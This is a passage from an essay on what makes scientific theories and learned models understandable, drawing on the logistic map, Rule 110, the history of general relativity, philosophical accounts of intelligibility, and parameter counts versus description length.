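$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n\,(1-x_n)$$

where $x_n$ is the population in year $n$ as a fraction of some maximum and $r$ is the only free parameter. Here are the first ten steps with $r = 4$ from two starting values that differ by one part in a thousand of the maximum:

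| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.808 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

By the eighth step the two populations are almost unrelated. On average the gap roughly doubles at each step until it is as large as it can get, so each extra decimal place in the starting value adds only about three steps of useful prediction. With $r = 2$, by contrast, both populations reach 0.500 within four steps and stay there. The formula is equally short and has the same number of parameters in both cases.

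This behaviour is chaotic, but a chaotic rule can still have a shortcut. For $r = 4$ there is an exact formula, $x_n = \sin^2(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0})$, so someone who knew the starting value perfectly could calculate step 1,000 without working through the earlier steps. Some other simple rules have no such shortcut in general.

An example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton, which is a row of black and white cells that all update together. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and the rule assigns a next colour to each, so eight bits specify it completely. A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black unless both neighbours are black.

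In work published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. Together with Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, this implies that no general method can tell, for every starting row, whether a particular pattern will ever appear. Someone who knows the whole rule may therefore have no better way to find out than to run it and see whether the pattern appears.

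Stephen Wolfram, who studied these automata in the 1980s, calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to find out what a system will do is to carry out essentially all of its steps. He applies the idea to trained models in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, though without a formal definition. In one of his examples the cells have three colours, so the rule has 27 entries. He wanted a rule whose pattern grows from one cell, survives for exactly 40 steps and then dies out. He started with a blank rule and changed entries at random, discarding changes that took him further from that goal, until he had a rule that met it. Anyone can read the 27 entries and look at a picture of the entire history, yet Wolfram finds no recognisable mechanism that makes the pattern stop at step 40.

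Wolfram concludes that trained neural networks also mostly work by complicated behaviour that happens to give the right results, and that people should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of them. This is a large generalization from small examples, which he judges largely by eye. Failing to see a mechanism does not prove that there is none, and he himself expects to find shortcuts in limited pockets. Cook's proof concerns what Rule 110 can do from carefully prepared starting rows, but its behaviour from many other rows is easy to predict.

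A single number can also be too hard to derive from a short theory, as in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Its main constants are the strength of the force and the masses of the six kinds of quark. Adding up the masses of a proton's three main quarks gives only about 1% of the proton's mass. The rest comes from the energy of the quarks and of the field that binds them.

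In the quantum theory of light and matter, physicists can calculate such energies as a series of rapidly shrinking corrections, because the electric force between particles is weak. The force inside a proton is too strong for this method. Physicists instead divide a small region of space and time into a grid and use a supercomputer to sample many possible configurations of the field. They had the theory of this force by 1973, but it took until 2008 to calculate the proton's mass from it to within a few per cent with full control of the errors.

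A long calculation can have a simple result. When two black holes merge, the object left behind quickly loses every feature except its mass and spin, and Roy Kerr's exact solution of 1963 describes it. So people can understand a good deal about the outcome of the simulation even if nobody can follow its millions of steps.

### Whether physicists understood the law all along

Someone who thinks that short theories are understandable could reply that Hahn and Lindquist understood Einstein's law well in 1964 but lacked a solution. Scorzato's account of interpretability implies something similar, since it requires people to understand the equations but lets computers carry out the steps.

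This reply works well for the proton and fairly well for black hole mergers. The Grand Challenge researchers knew what curvature and energy were, but they had trouble with particular ways of writing the equations for a computer. Some of the delay had even less to do with understanding. *Binary Black Hole Coalescence* (2007) says that work on the problem stopped between the 1970s and the early 1990s mainly because it required so much computing power.

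But the reply fails for the Schwarzschild radius. Physicists had the exact one-line solution from 1916, but disagreed for more than 40 years about what it described. Gullstrand had a second formula and did not recognise that it described the same spacetime, although the freedom to change coordinates is one of the assumptions behind the field equations. Räz's second test for understanding a model is whether people can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. Physicists had done the calculation and still could not agree on whether a falling stone would cross the Schwarzschild radius.

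Historians disagree about how badly Einstein went wrong. Schmidt, in *Schwarzschild and Synge once again*, writes that Einstein wrongly believed he had proved that no particle can cross the horizon. Norton thinks this kind of reading is unfair. When Einstein wrote in 1939 that falling bodies take infinitely long to reach the horizon, he specified that he meant coordinate time, and he argued separately that matter could never become compressed enough to expose the Schwarzschild radius. On Norton's account, Einstein treated the formula as primary and the geometry as an aid to thinking about it. Modern physicists treat the geometry as primary and correct the formula when it does not fit.

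Norton's defence of Einstein weakens the reply. If he is right, experts could agree on the field equations and every step of the algebra and still disagree about what the theory was about. His clearest example is a paper that Einstein and Rosen published in 1935. They took the flat, empty spacetime of special relativity and described it as an accelerating observer would. One coefficient in the resulting formula vanishes on a certain surface, and they interpreted this as a concentration of mass, whereas a modern physicist would say there is nothing there.

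Laue raised a related objection in 1950, asking how a gravitational field could exist in a spacetime with no curvature. Einstein answered that the presence of a gravitational field was marked by quantities other than curvature. These quantities depend on the choice of coordinates and describe how free bodies accelerate relative to them. So 35 years after completing the theory, Einstein did not accept the description of gravity as curvature that now opens most introductions to it.

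The dispute over gravitational waves arose partly from ignorance of solutions and partly from uncertainty about how to interpret them. Until the 1960s, nobody had calculated the radiation from a source in the full theory without approximations. But Rosen had an exact wave solution and still thought it carried no energy. Most people changed their minds because of an argument about which features of a solution are physical, and that argument did not involve solving any equations.

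Physicists can use general relativity without settling such questions. Norton accepts that Einstein's view of the Schwarzschild radius was adequate for astronomy in the solar system, where everything of interest happens far outside that radius, and telescoper admits to avoiding the puzzle of what space is by thinking only about the paths of particles and light rays. For other purposes the interpretation mattered a great deal, since there is little point in building a detector for waves that carry no energy. Within three weeks of the Chapel Hill conference, Joseph Weber and John Wheeler wrote a paper on how experiments might look for the waves, according to *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2018).

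## The view that understanding depends on what the reader already knows

Einstein's field equations had the same constants and the same length in 1960 as in 1916. Over those years, physicists acquired better coordinates, better pictures and more practice, and became able to see that a falling stone would cross the Schwarzschild radius and that a gravitational wave could heat a rod. We would expect this if a theory is understandable only to a particular person, depending on what that person already knows and can do.

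### Intelligibility as a skill

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed a general criterion for when a scientific theory is intelligible, and noted that which theories meet it can change over time. As de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) state it in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, a theory $T$ is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Räz's test of anticipating consequences without calculating is the same idea. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, expressed the same idea in a 1927 remark quoted in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024). He thought that physicists understood a theory when they could think through its experimental consequences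 qualitatively in all simple cases and had checked that it never led to contradictions.

The criterion is about skills because applying a theory's equations takes judgement. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (De Haro and de Regt, 2018) gives the example of hydrogen. Quantum mechanics does not include a list of true statements about hydrogen atoms, so a physicist has to build a model of the atom and decide what to idealise and what to approximate, without strict rules for doing so. Physicists learn this judgement through training and practice, and mostly cannot put it into words. A theory is intelligible to them when their skills suit its qualities.

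De Haro and de Regt also use the example of a student whose teacher asks why the globe is warming. The student correctly answers "because of the greenhouse effect", but may know the cause without understanding how it produces the warming. Understanding would mean being able to apply the knowledge and see what follows from it in particular cases.

Lord Kelvin's test of whether he understood something was whether he could make a mechanical model of it, and Erwin Schrödinger objected that nobody could visualise Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics. De Regt and Dieks treat models and pictures as tools that suit some people and some theories. In astrophysics, for example, some researchers understand a simulated star by imagining how it evolves, while others prefer a mathematical derivation.

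Intelligibility is therefore relative to people, but it isn't a matter of taste, because one can check whether a group of scientists can foresee a result. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, chose the criterion for this reason and applied it to discoveries that scientists make with computers. In one example, chemists calculated the structure of ammonia under high pressure and found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of densely packed NH₃. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a common process in acid-base chemistry, and other researchers can now use the idea at high pressure without running a simulation. Krenn and colleagues expected AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, to transform biochemistry, but at the time they considered it an oracle that did not directly give anyone new understanding.

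De Regt and colleagues compared nine disciplines and concluded that requiring an intelligible *theory* was too restrictive, because neuroscientists and psychologists often build models with little theory behind them. They now suggest the criterion should cover any representation of a phenomenon, which would presumably include a predictive model trained on data.

The criterion fits the history of general relativity well, since physicists found tools that made the theory easier to understand without reducing its number of constants. Schwarzschild's formula and Painlevé's describe the same spacetime, but Painlevé's makes it much easier to see that matter can cross the horizon. De Regt allows for this difference by requiring only that a theory be intelligible in at least one of its representations. Feynman's sticky bead argument is a nearly perfect example of the criterion because it establishes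 an important consequence of the theory with no exact calculation. Physicists today also use Penrose diagrams, which fit a whole spacetime into a finite picture and draw light rays at 45 degrees, so that a reader can see at once which events can influence which others.

One weakness is that the criterion does not specify how many consequences a person has to foresee. In 1930 physicists knew that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, but most of them were wrong about the Schwarzschild radius. It may be better to ask which consequences of a theory people can foresee than whether the theory is intelligible. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's 2017 book, raises another problem. For de Regt, an explanation gives understanding if it comes from an intelligible theory, agrees with observations and is consistent, but a just-so story made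 up to fit the facts might meet all three conditions.

### Interpretation as derivation from known principles

Rowan and Doostan also argue that interpretability depends on prior knowledge, but they emphasise knowledge of physical principles. They begin with the formula for a loaded beam, $u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending, in which displacement is proportional to load, and the second as the stiffening of a beam that has already bent a long way.

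Now let $F$ be the number of hours a student studies for a test and $u$ the student's score relative to the average. The formula is as sparse as before, but it is no longer clear what its two terms represent. The reader also loses the engineer's reason to distrust the formula where it turns downwards, because studying too much might really lower the score, for example through lack of sleep.

Rowan and Doostan add that even the engineer learns little from the formula. Someone who knows enough to interpret both terms already knew the mechanisms. They learn only that the mechanisms are present in this beam and how strong they are, which is useful but is not the discovery of a new law.

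Their next example is an equation that a computer might find for the concentration $c$ of a substance in a moving fluid, at position $x$ and time $t$:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -a\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x} + b\,\frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial x^2} + k\,c - s\,c\left|\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\right|$$

The left side is the change in concentration over time. On the right, the terms with $a$, $b$ and $k$ represent drift, spreading and a chemical reaction. The last term multiplies the concentration by the steepness of its slope and corresponds to no mechanism a specialist would recognise. Rowan and Doostan ask the reader to suppose that the equation nevertheless predicts new data correctly. One might object that the last term is unphysical. Rowan and Doostan answer that if people can interpret an equation only by deciding in advance which terms are meaningful, they can never discover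 anything new by interpreting equations.

Rowan and Doostan compare the transport equation, which has only four fitted numbers, with a published formula for the energy that an elastic material stores when it deforms. The formula, found with a sparse neural network, has eleven fitted numbers and exponentials nested inside a logarithm. They still consider it more interpretable, because specialists know what stored energy is and how it fits into the mechanics of materials. They would say the same if an ordinary, non-sparse neural network replaced the formula.

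This surprising conclusion shows how far Rowan and Doostan are from de Regt and Dieks. Rowan and Doostan admit that nobody can tell how the energy formula behaves by looking at it. A specialist knows what the formula is for, but may have to calculate to find out even roughly what it predicts for a new deformation. If so, the formula is interpretable by Rowan and Doostan's standard but does badly by de Regt and Dieks's. In Lipton's terms, a reader can explain what the part does without being able to simulate it.

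Kepler's laws produce the opposite disagreement. His third law says that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis, which is half the orbit's longest diameter. A planet whose orbit is four times as large therefore takes eight times as long to go round the Sun. His second law says that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. Kepler could easily foresee these consequences, so his laws were intelligible to him by de Regt and Dieks's criterion. For Rowan and Doostan, the laws became interpretable only when Newton derived them, because Kepler did not have the modern concept of gravitational force. Similarly, scientists knew the short laws that describe ideal gases for decades without learning from them how molecules behave.

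People can know what a law implies without knowing why it holds, and vice versa. Rowan and Doostan define interpretability in terms of knowing why a law holds, without reference to sparsity. They call a learned model interpretable if people can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model that people can derive in this way. An empirical component might be a constant such as $G$ or a measured relation between force and deformation.

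Oddly, this view implies that nobody can interpret the basic principles themselves, since there is nothing more basic to derive them from. Rowan and Doostan accept this, and write that scientists' hard-earned familiarity with concepts such as force and energy takes the place of interpretation. This familiarity can take a long time to develop. Christiaan Huygens found Newton's gravitational attraction absurd, and Gottfried Leibniz tried to explain it with a fluid that filled space. Rowan and Doostan also accept that the discovery of a new basic principle is not interpretable, which limits interpretable discoveries to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, or work within an established framework.

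The definition has strange consequences for gravity. If the field equations are basic principles, then not even an expert in general relativity can interpret them. Under this definition, Newton's law of gravity dates from the seventeenth century but became interpretable only in 1915, when physicists could derive it from Einstein's theory as an approximation for weak fields and slow bodies. The law would therefore be interpretable only because of a theory that most of the schoolchildren who use it will never learn.

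One could avoid the first of these results by starting from Carroll's four assumptions, which include the conservation of energy and momentum, and deriving the field equations from them. But then whether a theory is interpretable depends on which assumptions people decide to accept without explanation. Rowan and Doostan wanted a definition of interpretability that would be useful to people who apply machine learning to physical systems, and they do not claim it is the true one. Researchers in that field usually agree on which principles are basic.

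### Whether "simple" means "familiar"

If scientists have only familiarity with basic principles, that familiarity may also explain why some theories seem simple to them. In a 2025 talk, *Relativity wasn't in the training set*, Cranmer argues that it does. He works on symbolic regression software, and Rowan and Doostan counted one of his earlier papers among those that relied on sparsity alone.

Cranmer's example is addition. He points out that it is an abstract idea people had to invent, even though the expression $x + y$ looks very simple. They kept it because it was useful. For example, somebody who has one rock fewer than yesterday can infer that a neighbour took it. After enough use, addition began to seem simple. Cranmer thinks that every model people now call simple once seemed complex, and that scientists deceive themselves when they say a model is probably true because it is simple.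 In his view, they should say instead that it consists of tools that have worked before. He warns that a model scientists reject as too complex may seem simple once people are used to it.

Cranmer supports this with experience from symbolic regression. Users of a symbolic regression program choose the operations it builds formulas from, and the formulas predict new data best when those operations are common in the field the data come from. The dilogarithm, for example, is a special function that makes sense in particle physics but not in biology. Cranmer suggests that common operations may work better because they match patterns that occur in the field, and he does not think simplicity is the reason.

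However, he also observes that smaller expressions predict new data better, and attributes this to overfitting. Familiarity can't easily explain that. When two formulas are built from equally familiar parts, such as plus signs and logarithms, the shorter one still tends to predict better, so length has an effect apart from familiarity.

The two observations are compatible if we think of familiar operations as a language. A community of scientists develops a language in which the patterns it often meets are short to write down. Within that language, shorter formulas are less likely to fit noise. Physicists adopted tensors, one such language, because they were useful.

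However, both observations are about how well formulas predict, and a formula can predict well without anyone understanding it. Familiar parts do not guarantee understanding either. Rule 110 involves only black and white cells, but its consequences can be impossible to foresee.

### Whether physics is understood only by specialists

The same dependence on training supports a more sceptical argument. If somebody asks a particle physicist why she believes that the Higgs boson exists, she will probably answer that an otherwise successful theory predicted it and that experiments then found it. This is reassuring, but the listener still can't work out how the data would have looked without the particle, which would take years of training in quantum theory and statistics. When people say "we" understand physics, they mean that some thousands of specialists do. Everyone else trusts the specialists,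 partly because the resulting technology works.

On this argument, a person who spent twenty years studying a bank's credit model with hundreds of billions of weights might come to understand it as well as a physicist understands particles. In either case, nobody without similar training would understand the explanation.

The argument is right that "understood" often means "understood by somebody else". A customer who has been refused a loan gains little from an expert who could explain the decision to them only after a few years of lessons. But physics does have experts whose understanding other people can test. Feynman, for example, could show at Chapel Hill that he knew what a gravitational wave would do to a rod with beads on it. Nobody has mastered the credit model in this way, and it is an open question whether anyone could, however long they studied it.

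Training in physics also helps with new problems, while someone who had memorized the weights of one bank's model might have to start again when the bank retrained it.

### What schoolchildren can learn about curved space

If general relativity is difficult mainly because it is unfamiliar, people who learn about it early should find it easier. Kaur, Kersting and colleagues (2023) make a similar suggestion in *Developing and implementing an Einsteinian science curriculum from Years 3 to 10*. They cite many studies in which older school students and undergraduates struggled to connect relativity and quantum physics with classical physics and everyday experience. They think classical schooling may be part of the problem, because students who learn a Newtonian picture of reality must later replace it with an Einsteinian one.

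Kaur and colleagues work on Einstein-First, an Australian project that teaches these ideas to children from about age seven. In its first trial, in 2011, Year 6 pupils handled the ideas without difficulty. The project has since developed a curriculum for Years 3 to 10, and Kaur and colleagues describe the learning outcomes of 315 students in six schools as generally positive.

The lessons avoid tensors. Students use magnets to mark out triangles on a wok and find that the angles do not add up to 180 degrees. (The effect is clearer on a globe, where a triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.) Students also follow the paths of toy cars on a curved surface and see that lines that start out parallel can meet.

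The project measures what students learn by giving them the same questions before and after the course. *Teaching Einsteinian Physics at Schools* (2017) describes a 15-minute test with open questions such as "What is light?" *Teaching the Einsteinian gravity paradigm* (2017) reports a trial with Year 9 students in which fewer than 10% scored more than half marks before the course, and scores rose sharply afterwards. Some of the students with the lowest initial scores caught up with those who had started highest. *Evaluation of 14 to 15 Year Old Students' Understanding and Attitude* (2017) gives average scores of 100%, 100%, 90% and 73% on four questions about the geometry of curved surfaces.

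Some of this learning lasts at least a few weeks. *Physics for the masses* (2021) describes a study in a primary school where most pupils at first explained gravity by its everyday effects. A month after the activities, most pupils described it as a deformation. One wrote that the Sun "deforms the space and makes the gravity".

These results suggest that the idea of curved space isn't too hard for children, but it is less clear that starting young is an advantage. *Einsteinian gravitational concepts throughout secondary school* (2023) describes a single lesson in which 183 students at a state school in England drew triangles on balloons. About 77% wanted to learn more. The students appreciated the effects of curvature, but the researchers concluded that a deeper understanding would take more than one lesson. Students aged about 14 to 18 understood the ideas better than younger students, and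 the researchers recommended the material for the last two years of school.

If Newtonian schooling were the main obstacle, the older students should have done worse, since they had received more of it. But older students do better at most school subjects, and one lesson is very different from a several-year curriculum. A better test would compare students of the same age who had and had not learned Newtonian physics first. This would be hard to arrange because nearly all schools teach Newton's physics and few teach Einstein's.

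The questions about curved surfaces also cover only a small part of general relativity. A wok's surface can illustrate curved space but not time, and an apple falls mainly because of the part of the metric that describes time. That part also makes clocks near the ground run slightly slower than clocks higher up. A student could answer every question about triangles correctly without being able to explain why the apple falls. In the primary school study, one pupil wrote that geometry in space is different from geometry on Earth. The pupil seems to have thought of curvature as far away, although in Einstein's theory it is also present on Earth.

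De Haro and de Regt would probably compare such pupils to the student who has learned to say "the greenhouse effect". Some may know that mass curves space and still be unable to apply the idea to a new case. To find out, a teacher would have to ask about a situation the lessons had not covered, such as whether two clocks on different floors of a tall building will stay in step.

Being able to calculate seems to be a separate ability from having intuition. The commenter on telescoper's post could do the mathematics of curved space but had little intuition for it. The Australian students had some of that intuition without knowing any of the mathematics. Lessons with woks may give students a qualitative grasp much earlier than university courses do, but they do not help anyone derive the 42.9 arcseconds of Mercury's orbit.

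### Whether training can make anything intelligible

If intelligibility depends on skills that people can acquire, perhaps enough training would make any model intelligible. Calling a model intelligible would then describe only the people using it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a related worry, that de Regt's general notion of intelligibility could become a catch-all, though it says his criterion gives the notion enough content. The problem is also practical, because a company could answer any complaint that its model was opaque by saying that the users needed more training.

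But training cannot make everything intelligible. If a theory is only a look-up table of unrelated results, learning half of it doesn't help predict the other half. Similarly, no amount of practice will teach a person to predict the outcome of Rule 110 from every starting row, because no general method exists.

Even where training would work in principle, some things require far more of it than others. Somebody who learned one weight of a neural network every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to learn a billion, and would still not know what the network would do. Physics students usually need a few years of university before they can work with Einstein's field equations, and most of what they learn is useful for other theories too. Schoolchildren need a few lessons to learn that parallel lines can meet on a curved surface.

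One can compare models by how long a given kind of reader would have to train to predict a given kind of result. That time depends on the reader and the task, but once those are fixed, it depends only on the model. Having few parameters makes a model more interpretable only if it shortens the training. For general relativity, most of the training is in mathematics that a count of its constants leaves out.

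## Whether counting parameters measures simplicity

A parameter count leaves out the mathematics a reader has to learn, and it doesn't reliably measure how complex the model itself is either. A model can have thousands of parameters and behave very simply, or have only one and be as complicated as any data set.

### Fitting anything with one parameter

Enrico Fermi credited John von Neumann with the joke that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant, and that a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk. In 2018 Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester fit an elephant with one parameter. Mother Jones (2018) reported that his equation can fit any scatterplot if the user chooses the parameter with extreme precision.

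Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how to encode a dataset in a single parameter. Boué writes every data value as a binary fraction, keeps a fixed number of bits of each, and joins them into one long string, which is the parameter. To recover the values, Boué multiplies the parameter by a power of two and discards the whole-number part, which moves the next value to the front.

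The values 0.8125, 0.25 and 0.5625 can be written in binary with 4 bits each, as 1101, 0100 and 1001. Joined together, these bits make a single parameter, 0.110101001001 in binary or 0.830322265625 in decimal, which is within 1/16 of the first value. Multiplying it by 16 gives 13.28515625, and dropping the 13 leaves 0.28515625, which is within 1/16 of the second. Multiplying that by 16 gives 4.5625, and dropping the 4 leaves exactly the third. For 100 data points at 8 bits each, the parameter has 800 bits, or about 240 decimal digits.

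Discarding whole numbers makes the function jump, so Boué also gives a smooth version:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the position of a value in the list, $\tau$ is the number of bits per value and $\alpha$ is the parameter. The formula is the exact solution of the logistic map with $r = 4$, sampled every $\tau$ steps. The map is hard to predict because each step depends on a further binary digit of the starting value. Boué chooses those digits to encode the data. With suitable values of $\alpha$, he produces drawings of animals, small colour pictures and a recording of a man saying "Hello world".

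Counting parameters would make this formula simpler than general relativity, which has both $G$ and $\Lambda$, but the formula does not compress the data. Its parameter needs 800 bits to store 800 bits of data, and the digits after the 800th are arbitrary, so the formula cannot usefully predict the 101st data point. Boué shows this failure on a time series.

The constants of general relativity contain very little information by comparison. Physicists have measured $G$ to about five digits, and Strassler (2023), in *Is Einstein's Theory of General Relativity Truly Elegant?*, puts the uncertainty in $\Lambda$ at a few per cent. Together, the two values contain about 20 bits. A small error in $G$ also changes every prediction slightly, whereas an error in the 500th bit of $\alpha$ makes one data point badly wrong and doesn't affect most of the others.

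### Simple behaviour from thousands of parameters

Neural networks show the opposite problem. They can predict new data well even with far more parameters than data points, when one would expect them to overfit. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that predicted new data best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

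Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, looked for the reason in a small problem that they could analyse almost completely. They trained networks on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function is a table of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ such tables. The networks had ten layers of 40 units and well over 10,000 weights, enough to represent any of the tables.

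Mingard and colleagues trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ tables agree with the training data but differ on the test inputs. A learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing. The networks did much better than guessing when the true table was simple.

To find out why, Mingard and colleagues set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which table the network computed. Simple tables came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a table $f$ followed roughly

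$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $K(f)$ is an estimate of the table's description length, based on how well a standard compression method can shrink it. Complicated tables are much more numerous, because the number of tables with complexity $K$ grows as about $2^K$. The two effects nearly cancel. An untrained network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple table as a complicated one, and training then finds a simple table if one fits the data.

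They then weakened this preference without changing the number of weights, by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The networks still reached zero errors on the training data but did significantly worse on the test when the true table was simple. Even these networks favoured the simplest tables over the average one by a factor of about $10^{25}$, but this wasn't enough because the complicated tables outnumber the simple ones by even more. When the true table was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly.

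This is good evidence that the number of weights does not determine how complex a network's behaviour will be, since both kinds of network had the same number. But the evidence comes from tables with 128 entries, which are tiny compared with what commercial networks learn. Learning a simple table also does not make a network's weights readable. If the network had learned to answer "yes" whenever its third input was "yes", someone looking at the 10,000 weights would probably not notice, and would do better to try all 128 combinations of inputs.

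### Why description length depends on the language

Counting bits instead of parameters, as Boué recommends, solves both problems. The parameter that encodes 100 data points then counts as 800 bits, and a network that has learned a simple table counts as only a few if we describe the table instead of the weights.

The theoretical limit is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute it in general. Writing a program that produces the output proves that the output's complexity is at most the program's length, but a shorter program may exist.

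The choice of programming language can change this length only by a limited amount. Suppose that $K_A(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ in language A and $K_B(x)$ is the length in language B. A programmer can write an interpreter for B in language A. Put the interpreter in front of any program written in B, and the result is a program in A. If $c$ is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, one in each direction, then

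$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

The constant $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$, so it is negligible when $x is very complex. But *Complexity and intelligence* points out that a short message can benefit a great deal from information already in the language.

A network with a billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 billion bits, so adding an interpreter of 100,000 bits changes the total by about 0.001%. Informal estimates for general relativity are a few thousand bits in Python, or fewer than 500 lines of code, which at 30 characters a line would be up to 120,000 bits before compression. These are guesses by people who had not written the program. Even so, general relativity is almost certainly shorter than a large network, unless somebody can compress the network's weights enormously. We can't rank two theories of a few thousand bits each as confidently, because a change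 of programming language could reverse their order.

The choice of notation matters even within physics. According to *Two Dogmas of Dynamicism* (2020), one can write the same equation in simpler or more complicated ways even within a single coordinate system. Any expression that uses coordinates also carries extra structure, the choice of coordinates, that a coordinate-free expression doesn't have.

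### Whether Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's

In his short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, imagined a superintelligence that watches webcam video of a falling apple. He wrote that by the third frame it would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis. His reason was that "the physics of our universe is not that complicated in an absolute sense". The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that this is wrong or at least misleading.

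Most of titotal's argument is about evidence. Nothing in the video distinguishes Einstein's theory from Newton's, and little in it suggests even Newton's. To explain the falling apple by Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to assume an object off screen about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything it could see. Assuming that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate would be much simpler. This is a good point about description length, because the relevant total includes the assumptions about the world that a theory requires as well as its laws. Constant acceleration is the shortest account of three frames of a falling apple, but it doesn't describe the orbits of the planets.

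But titotal also treats Newtonian gravity as the simpler theory, and this is harder to establish. The obvious argument is that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and less code:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A programmer can simulate a planet's orbit with this formula in a few lines of code, but a program for general relativity has to define the metric, the curvature and the derivatives that connect them.

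One problem with this argument is that a program that solves an equation efficiently is much longer than the equation. The programs that simulate merging black holes are long partly because they have to finish in a reasonable time without becoming unstable. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time, so a short program would count even if it took longer than the age of the universe to run. Leaving out running time is right if we want to know how simple a law is, rather than how easy it is to use.

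Newton's formula also assumes a lot of geometry. The symbol $r$ is a straight-line distance in flat space, measured at a single moment that is the same for everyone. A full description would have to include these ideas, but they are so familiar that they are easy to overlook. *General Relativity As an Aether Theory* (2010) describes how this affected early opinion of Einstein's theory. A main objection was that general relativity used ten gravitational potentials, the components of the metric, where Newton had used one. But if physicists had written Newton's theory for a space that might be curved, they would have counted seven: the old potential and six numbers at each point for the geometry of space, which Newton's theory would have left undetermined.

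Physicists can go further and rewrite Newton's theory so that gravity is curvature, as it is in Einstein's. Bodies then follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime, and there is no gravitational force. In this form, which the mathematician Élie Cartan developed in the 1920s, the field equation is

$$R_{\mu\nu} = 4\pi G\rho\; t_\mu t_\nu$$

where $\rho$ is the density of matter and $t_\mu$ describes how absolute time increases from place to place. This is about as short as Einstein's equation. *The cosmological constant problem* (2025) concludes that being geometric is therefore not what distinguishes general relativity from Newton's theory.

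However, the symbols in Cartan's equation need more explanation than those in Einstein's. In general relativity, one metric measures both time and distance and determines how objects fall freely. Newton's spacetime has no such metric, so Cartan's theory needs a clock field for absolute time, a separate metric for space, and a rule for free fall that these two do not determine. It also needs conditions that keep the three consistent.

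| | Written with flat space and universal time | Written with curved spacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory | One potential and one short equation | A clock field, a metric for space, a separate rule for free fall, and one short equation |
| Einstein's theory | Ten potentials and ten coupled equations | One metric and one short equation |

So Newton's theory looks simpler in the language most people learn at school, and Einstein's looks simpler in the language of geometry. In 1917 the physicist Erich Kretschmann argued that any theory can be written in a form that does not depend on coordinates, as the geometric one does not. As Norton explains, Kretschmann thought Einstein's demand for equations valid in all coordinates tested only mathematical ingenuity and placed no limit on the physics. If Kretschmann was right, independence from coordinates does not make geometry the fairer choice.

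Einstein's solution was to prefer whichever theory is simpler when both are written in geometric form. But this doesn't explain why geometry should be the language of comparison. Someone who wants to navigate a spacecraft to Mars has good reason to choose Newton's language, but someone who already accepts special relativity has good reason to choose Einstein's, because Newton's law requires a universal time that special relativity doesn't have.

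Lovelock's theorem is a precise result in Einstein's favour, and *General Relativity and Cosmology* (2016) treats it as a rigorous definition of the "unique simplicity" of general relativity. In four dimensions, the conditions that Carroll's derivation places on the geometric side of the field equation allow only the Einstein tensor plus a cosmological term. A physicist who accepts these conditions has only two constants left to specify. But the theorem does not explain why higher derivatives should be excluded, and excluding them is itself partly a preference for simple equations.

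### Equations with infinitely many terms

General relativity becomes very long in the language of particle physics. Particle physicists describe a force as the exchange of particles, which for gravity are called gravitons. They write the metric as $g = \eta + h$, where $\eta$ is flat spacetime and $h$ is a small disturbance made of gravitons.

The field equations contain the inverse of the metric, which has no finite expression in powers of $h$. An ordinary number shows the problem:

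$$\frac{1}{1+h} = 1 - h + h^2 - h^3 + \dots$$

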